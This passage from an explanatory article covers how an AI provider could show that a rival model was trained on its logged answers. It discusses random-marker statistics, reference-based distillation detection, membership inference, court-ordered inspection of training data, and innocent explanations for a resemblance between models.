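C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* markers from *n*. In the example, *n* is 40 and *p* is 1 in 20, so a model not trained on the logged answers would match two names on average. Suppose the rival model matches nine. The probability of nine or more matches by chance is about one in 7,700.

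The student model could produce this result after memorising only a few of the names. If it had memorised eight of the 40, it would probably match one or two of the others by luck, for a total of nine or ten.

The random draw makes the calculation reliable. A rival model that wasn't trained on the logged answers may have a favourite name for imaginary businesses, but the chance that it matches the name the provider drew is at most one in 20 for each question. Separate draws also make the matches independent. If the provider had chosen 40 phrases that seemed typical of its own model, other models might well use them too. The table shows how quickly nine matches out of 40 would then become weak evidence.

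| Chance rate for each marker | Matches expected from an innocent model | Probability of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2 | 1 in 7,700 |
| 10 per cent | 4 | 1 in 65 |
| 20 per cent | 8 | 41 per cent |

The provider should also disclose how many models it tested. If it tried the same 40 questions on 100 models that had not been trained on its answers, there would be about a 1.3 per cent chance that at least one would match nine or more answers.

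### Tests of resemblance

A provider that used neither a watermark nor markers can still test whether the rival model resembles its own more closely than independent models do. Comparing answers alone is a poor test because good models give similar answers to easy questions. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the probability that the provider's model assigns to the rival's answers, then subtracts the same measure for independent models' answers.

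Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher's answer, they calculate

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect),

where ℓ is the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens. A high score means that the answer has become much more predictable since the earlier version. Suppose that fine-tuning reduced ℓ from 1.4 to 1.1 for the provider's tax answers, but only from 1.4 to 1.3 for another company's. The scores would be 0.3 and 0.1, which points to the provider. The method suits the bookkeeping firm's case, because the open model that the firm started from is the natural earlier version. The tester does need the token probabilities of the rival model.

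Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 of their students, using about 200 questions to choose among four possible teachers. The *p*-values ranged from 10⁻⁷¹ to 10⁻¹²¹. The smallest is 0.25²⁰⁰, the probability that a teacher picked at random would come first on all 200 questions. In one experiment, they could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. But each student's fine-tuning data came entirely from one teacher, so these results do not show how small a share of a mixed training set the method could detect.

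Those tiny probabilities also hold only if the real teacher is among the candidates. When the researchers had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, they detected 13 of the 19 students. After removing the true teacher from the list, they made no false accusations if they had calibrated the test on other students of that teacher, but accused the wrong model in five of the 19 cases if they had calibrated it only on students of other teachers. A provider that tests only for its own model, using a threshold calibrated on other companies' models, risks the same mistake.

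Hidden reasoning also complicates proof. In tests on publicly released models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, identification fell from 100 per cent to zero when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. A provider could use its own model's hidden reasoning in the test, but the defendant's expert couldn't repeat the result unless the provider disclosed that reasoning.

Two other approaches train additional models for comparison. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains one group of students on the teacher's reasoning and another on independent reference answers, then checks which group the suspect resembles. In a preliminary study with a single teacher, this method detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains stand-ins for both the suspect and the teacher, and compares which of their internal components handle each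 kind of task.

The provider can run all of these tests without a log, because it can generate new answers. With a log of full text, it can also run a more specific test called membership inference, which checks whether the suspect model assigns unusually high probability to particular passages. The provider could compare the answers it sent to the firm with alternative answers to the same questions, never sent to anyone. In the 2024 study, Sander and colleagues used this method to reach a *p* of 10⁻³⁰ without a watermark, but only with the suspect's weights and precise knowledge of its training data.

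### Court-ordered disclosure of the training data

The most direct evidence is the rival's training set. In an American lawsuit, the provider can ask to inspect it during discovery, under Rule 34 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. A judge might let an independent expert compare the two sides' files in four steps:

1. remove formatting from the training examples and the logged answers;
2. calculate hashes to find exact matches;
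3. search the remaining text for long shared passages, which would reveal light editing;
4. check a sample of the matches by hand, together with the scripts that loaded the files for training.

A long exact match between a logged answer and a training example is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because even the same model rarely words a 300-word answer identically twice. A short answer such as "Yes, 70 per cent" could easily have come from another source. The provider's answers don't have to make up any minimum share of the training set for this method to work. If they were only 1 per cent of 500,000 examples, the expert would still have 5,000 to find. The error rate depends on how much editing the search tolerates, and the expert can measure it by running the same search on another customer's answers.

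If the provider kept neither the text nor hashes of it, a watermark may still help, because it is much stronger in the training text than in the student model. In the 2024 study, about 100 tokens of watermarked text were enough for a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶. In the *TextSeal* experiments, a single worked answer with a SynthID watermark typically gave a *p*-value of around 10⁻¹⁴. The expert could establish that the provider's model wrote the training examples, but not which customer received them.

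Inspection of training data can fail. In *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on computers it controlled, and in November 2024 its engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work. A defendant may also have deleted the training set before it expected a lawsuit. The provider could then ask for the model's weights, which would permit the more sensitive watermark tests.

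### Innocent explanations for a resemblance

A very small *p*-value is strong evidence against coincidence, but a model can learn from a provider's answers even if its developer didn't collect them through an API account.

Developers can train on another model's answers by accident, because people publish AI answers on forums, in articles and in public code, and developers collect those pages for training. Anthropic notes that a watermark remains in copied text. Sander and colleagues mention another accidental route, in which workers paid to write training examples use a chatbot to produce them.

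Two models can also be alike because they learned from the same data, such as the same tax guide or the answers of the same older model. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its most likely teacher models appeared to be two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, did not conclude that OpenAI had copied either. They had no suitable earlier version for comparison, and both Chinese models may themselves have learned from OpenAI's o1.

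In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Such a mistake is weak evidence of extraction, because a model can learn the name from the many conversations on the web in which a chatbot calls itself ChatGPT. It is especially weak evidence against a customer that deploys the model in its own product, because the answers that customer saved usually give the product's name instead.

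Finally, the developer may have bought the data from a third party, as SenseTime did with Claude conversations.

| Explanation | What full text can establish | What metadata can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Whether the matching answers were online before the rival trained, once an expert searches for them | Nothing about which answers match |
| Shared training data | Whether the common wording appears in an older source, or includes a random marker that no older source could contain | Whether the account used the provider's model before the rival trained |
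| Misnaming | Whether any answer to this account contained the provider's name | Which model the account used |
| Purchase from a third party | Which account received the matching answers | Whether the developer had an account in its own name |

Full-text logs are most persuasive when the rival's model reproduces private details. If it repeats 30 made-up business names that the provider sent only to the bookkeeping firm, and a search finds none of those answers online, neither the public web nor a shared textbook is a plausible source. The answers must have come from the firm or someone with access to its data. The provider can't tell from the log whether the firm trained the model, sold the answers or had them stolen, so it would still need sales contracts, payment records or access logs from the firm.

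Metadata can't rule out any of the four explanations, but it can sometimes be enough to clear a customer. If the rival finished training its model in February and the customer opened its account in March, the answers logged for that account did not train the model.
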